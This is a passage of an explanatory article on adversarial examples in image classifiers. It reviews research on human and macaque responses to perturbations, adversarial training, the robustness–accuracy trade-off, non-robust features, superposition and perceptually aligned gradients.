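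These people may not have been wrong. If the perturbation adds enough cat-like features to a picture of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description of the result. Gaziv and colleagues did not test viewers with unlimited time, so their experiment cannot settle this. It is better evidence that robust models and people respond to similar features than that people are easy to fool. Smaller changes can raise the same doubt. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations of up to 8 steps out of 255, built to fool a defended network, fairly often changed what people saw too. This was an informal observation rather than an experiment.

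Recordings from monkeys suggest that fainter patterns can also have strong effects inside the visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. On the first day, they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to ordinary photographs. Overnight, they fitted a neural network to those responses and used it to design perturbations that should excite one chosen site and leave the others alone. They showed the monkeys the perturbed pictures the next day.

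The changes were nearly invisible, yet one site that had fired 54 to 294 times a second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. Nearby sites changed little. A faint pattern can therefore pass through the eye and affect high-level vision, at least when researchers design it around the animal's own neurons. The 2018 team had no such access to their participants' brains and used perturbations designed for other networks, so people may have weaknesses that this method does not reveal. In the monkey experiment, however, the researchers measured neural activity and did not test what the monkeys thought the pictures showed.

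### Where robust models and people disagree

Robust models can still classify pictures very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, one giving the label "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". The pictures contained object-like forms that people mostly classified the same way, so they were neither perturbed photographs nor the usual fooling images. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

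Each of the four models matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This contrast is less dramatic than it looks because the four models' scores had to average 50%. Whenever two models disagree and a person must pick one of their two labels, exactly one model matches. The experiment could still have found that one model matched people much more often than the others, but it did not. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model with human-like category boundaries would have scored about 86%.

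A further comparison avoids the problem by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust models that had played no part in making them. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models that best resisted perturbation matched people no better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues attributed this to robustness training, which keeps a model's answers stable for images very close to real photographs but does not directly teach it where the boundaries between categories should lie further away.

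## Do networks use real features that people miss, and can they be trained to see more as people do?

Most robust models come from adversarial training. The method goes back to the panda paper, and Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT made it far more effective in 2018. It lowers a network's average error on the worst allowed version of each training picture, rather than on the original pictures as ordinary training does. The program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbations that raise the error most, usually by taking several small steps along the gradient and pulling the picture back whenever it passes the limit. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed pictures their correct labels. The search makes training much slower.

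Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories. The ordinary network labelled 95.25% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but none under worst-case perturbations of total size 0.5. (Gaziv and colleagues also measured perturbations by total size. Spread evenly over a picture this small, 0.5 changes each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255.) The adversarially trained network labelled 70.90% correctly under the same perturbations, but only 90.83% of the unaltered pictures.

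Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tried to explain that loss in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They found that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary pictures when training pictures were scarce, especially with handwritten digits, as one might expect from a method that gives the network extra, difficult examples. With the full collections, it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, and stronger perturbations lowered it further.

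### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Their explanation starts from an invented task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example is a list of numbers, called features. The first feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The others are weak, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre very slightly on the label's side of zero. With 10,000 weak features, the centre can be 0.03 for the label +1 and −0.03 for the label −1.

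A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them divides the random spread by √10,000, or 100, to 0.01 and leaves the centre at 0.03. The average is then typically three standard deviations from zero and has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. Together, the weak features are more reliable than the strong one, so ordinary training leads a classifier to depend on them.

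An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the centre of all the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which gives their average the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. Each change is tiny compared with the random spread of a weak feature, and far too small to flip the strong one. The many small changes add up, as they do in the linear account of the panda. The toy model also explains why the classifier would learn such weights: they make it more accurate.

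Tsipras and his co-authors proved that no classifier can avoid this problem in their model. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. When p is 0.95, this limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

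Counting examples shows where the 19% comes from. The strong feature is right in 950 out of 1,000 examples and wrong in the other 50, where it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier that makes at most 10 errors must follow the weak features in at least 40 of these 50 conflicts. The attacker can turn each of the 950 easy examples into the same kind of conflict, but with the weak features misleading. The classifier can't distinguish these from the natural conflicts, so it follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 of the 950 right. If all 10 of its errors were on the natural conflicts, it also gets the 50 remaining examples wrong, because the attacker can make them look like easy examples of the opposite label.

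More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the task. But the theorem covers only this invented task. Ilyas and colleagues described a similar task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds it but ordinary training does not. Classifying photographs could be more like either task. People seem to be both accurate and robust, though Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore weak patterns that networks use.

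Experiments on real data gave the toy model some support. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, it gave weight even to barely informative pixels, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels back raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness.

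### Learning from pictures with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues looked for weak features of this kind in photographs. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it. To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

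1. Take a training picture from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and choose a wrong label, such as "frog".
2. Perturb the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "frog".
3. Store it under the label "frog", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

When the wrong labels were random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, which suggests the perturbations carried useful information. A harder version followed a fixed rule, labelling every dog a "frog", every frog a "horse", and so on. Anything visible in those pictures pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still got 43.7% right. Only 16.2% of its answers followed the rule, so it had learned more from the faint patterns than from the visible animals and vehicles.

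The researchers also tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. For each picture, they altered an unrelated one until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the last layers of an adversarially trained network, then gave it the original's label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way reached 85.40% standard accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy against adversarial changes of total size 0.5. That robust accuracy is well below the 70.90% from adversarial training, but ordinary training on the original pictures had given 0%, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

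This account would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up the same non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned the most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another network.

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations had also added faint traces of robust features. Using only ten features taken from a robust model, he got 23.5% accuracy from the pictures with random wrong labels, so the 63.3% overstates what non-robust features contribute. With the fixed rule he got 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% from that rule is better evidence of their contribution.

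Nakkiran (2019) posed a more basic challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others kept giving the correct label. With ε at 8 on the 0–255 scale, they fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations. The resulting adversarial examples contained nothing useful to learn. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new network got only 2.5% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations.

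Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones after giving 10% of them the wrong label. This task has a simple robust solution and no subtle patterns to exploit. Once the network had fitted almost every training label, including the wrong ones, tiny changes to the squares could flip almost all its answers, but it was robust if training stopped early.

The MIT group accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data are the only cause. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. None of these experiments used the panda. Its perturbation was made from one network's gradient, with no step to prevent transfer, so the method was closer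 to the standard one than to Nakkiran's. This similarity makes the perturbation more likely to contain useful features, but does not show that it does.

### Real properties or artefacts?

A pattern can help predict a label without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner argued that such a pattern could be an artefact, created partly by the method of observation, and that researchers had wrongly assumed that anything other than random noise must be a real signal. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but nobody standing in the scene would see the flare. Buckner used to get visual migraines on one sunlit forest cycling route and nowhere else in Germany. The jagged shapes he saw predicted the forest perfectly, even though his visual system produced them.

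He also warned against dismissing a feature because people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to those birds. Non-robust features could be like the plumage or like the flare, and predictive success alone does not show which.

Buckner proposed checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing that feature changes anything else in the world. The five designs that Ilyas and colleagues tested are a start on the first check, but all five were image classifiers trained on the same altered pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard. If non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. The paper concludes that non-robust features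 are not real features.

In a newer paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that more of the cause lies inside the network. They start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many shared neurons. This is called superposition. The patterns overlap a little, so each feature slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures contain few features at once, and the network can suppress the small amount of interference. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, so that their interference adds up to a strong false signal.

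Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features a network packed in by varying how often each feature appeared. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The effect also ran the other way, as adversarial training reduced the packing. Average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

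In a real image classifier, ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the classifier more robust reduced superposition, the overlap between its features, and they could test this only indirectly. They trained a second program to reconstruct the classifier's activity from a few features at a time. Its reconstructions were more accurate for more robust classifiers, as one would expect if their features overlapped less. Pictures with strong perturbations built in many steps activated 2.8 times as many features in the classifier's last stage as ordinary pictures did. The fast gradient sign method, which made the panda image, increased the number of active features in that stage by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not say how much of the network's vulnerability is caused by superposition.

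The proposal can also account for the mislabelling experiment. On this view, a new network learns something from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. The faint patterns would then be partly what Buckner calls artefacts, since they would depend on how networks store features as well as on what is in the photographs.

### Gradients that people can read

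If adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, its gradients should change too. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients as pictures, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. The researchers then allowed perturbations far larger than those used in training. Pictures perturbed to fool the adversarially trained networks often looked like members of another class, while those made for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals.

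The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory" and judged the pictures by eye. Some of the resemblance to human vision also follows from the design, because they chose small pixel changes that they expected people to ignore, then trained the network to ignore them too. But nothing in the training required it to use edges, so its use of edges is more informative. Gaziv and colleagues' later experiment supports this result with evidence beyond the researchers' own impressions, since perturbations from a robust model changed what people reported seeing.

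Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Adversarial training is not the only way to produce them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a picture many times and averages the network's outputs so that no small change can have much effect. They turned noise into pictures resembling a chosen category by following the gradients, though a "solar dish" came out as several overlapping dishes.

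Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks on unperturbed pictures only, but added a penalty whenever the gradient for a label pointed away from a meaningful direction. In the crudest version, that direction led from the current picture towards one arbitrary picture of the target category. In the best version, it came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

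| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, total size 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned gradients, from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, limiting total size | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, limiting each value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Even the crudest version reached 46.63% accuracy against perturbations of total size 0.5. This is good evidence that aligned gradients are more than a side effect of robustness, since training networks to have them made the networks robust without any perturbed training pictures.

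All three robust networks in the table lost standard accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the training method and the network. Adding the gradient penalty to another form of adversarial training, in a larger network, raised standard accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59% and robust accuracy at ε = 8 from 43.54% to 45.78%. In a vision transformer, a design that needs a lot of data, the penalty alone raised standard accuracy from 80.51% to 85.75% and robust accuracy at total size 0.5 from under 1% to 61.02%. Ganz and colleagues suggested that the penalty had kept the network from overfitting a small training set. This fits the benefit that Tsipras and colleagues had seen when pictures were scarce. These results are from 2023, and researchers can now do better. In 2025 Gorton and Lewis still described the tension between the two kinds of accuracy as fundamental. They argued that if superposition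 is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network must lose some of the capacity it gains by packing features together.

More robustness does not always bring a network closer to human perception. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trained networks to different levels of robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model. Alignment between the two rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

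Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of change to an image. Some changes turn one plausible photograph into another, for instance by altering the shape of an ear. Most others, such as adding static, make the image less like anything a camera would record. Moderate robustness training made networks less sensitive to the second kind but left them about as sensitive to the first. Stronger training made them less sensitive to both, and their accuracy fell steeply because they began to ignore differences between categories.

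Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that robustness training must work this way. They used a neural network designed to approximate human similarity judgments to score alignment, and did not ask people about these gradients. But their result is consistent with Reznik and colleagues' finding that the most robust models matched people's choices no better than other robust models.
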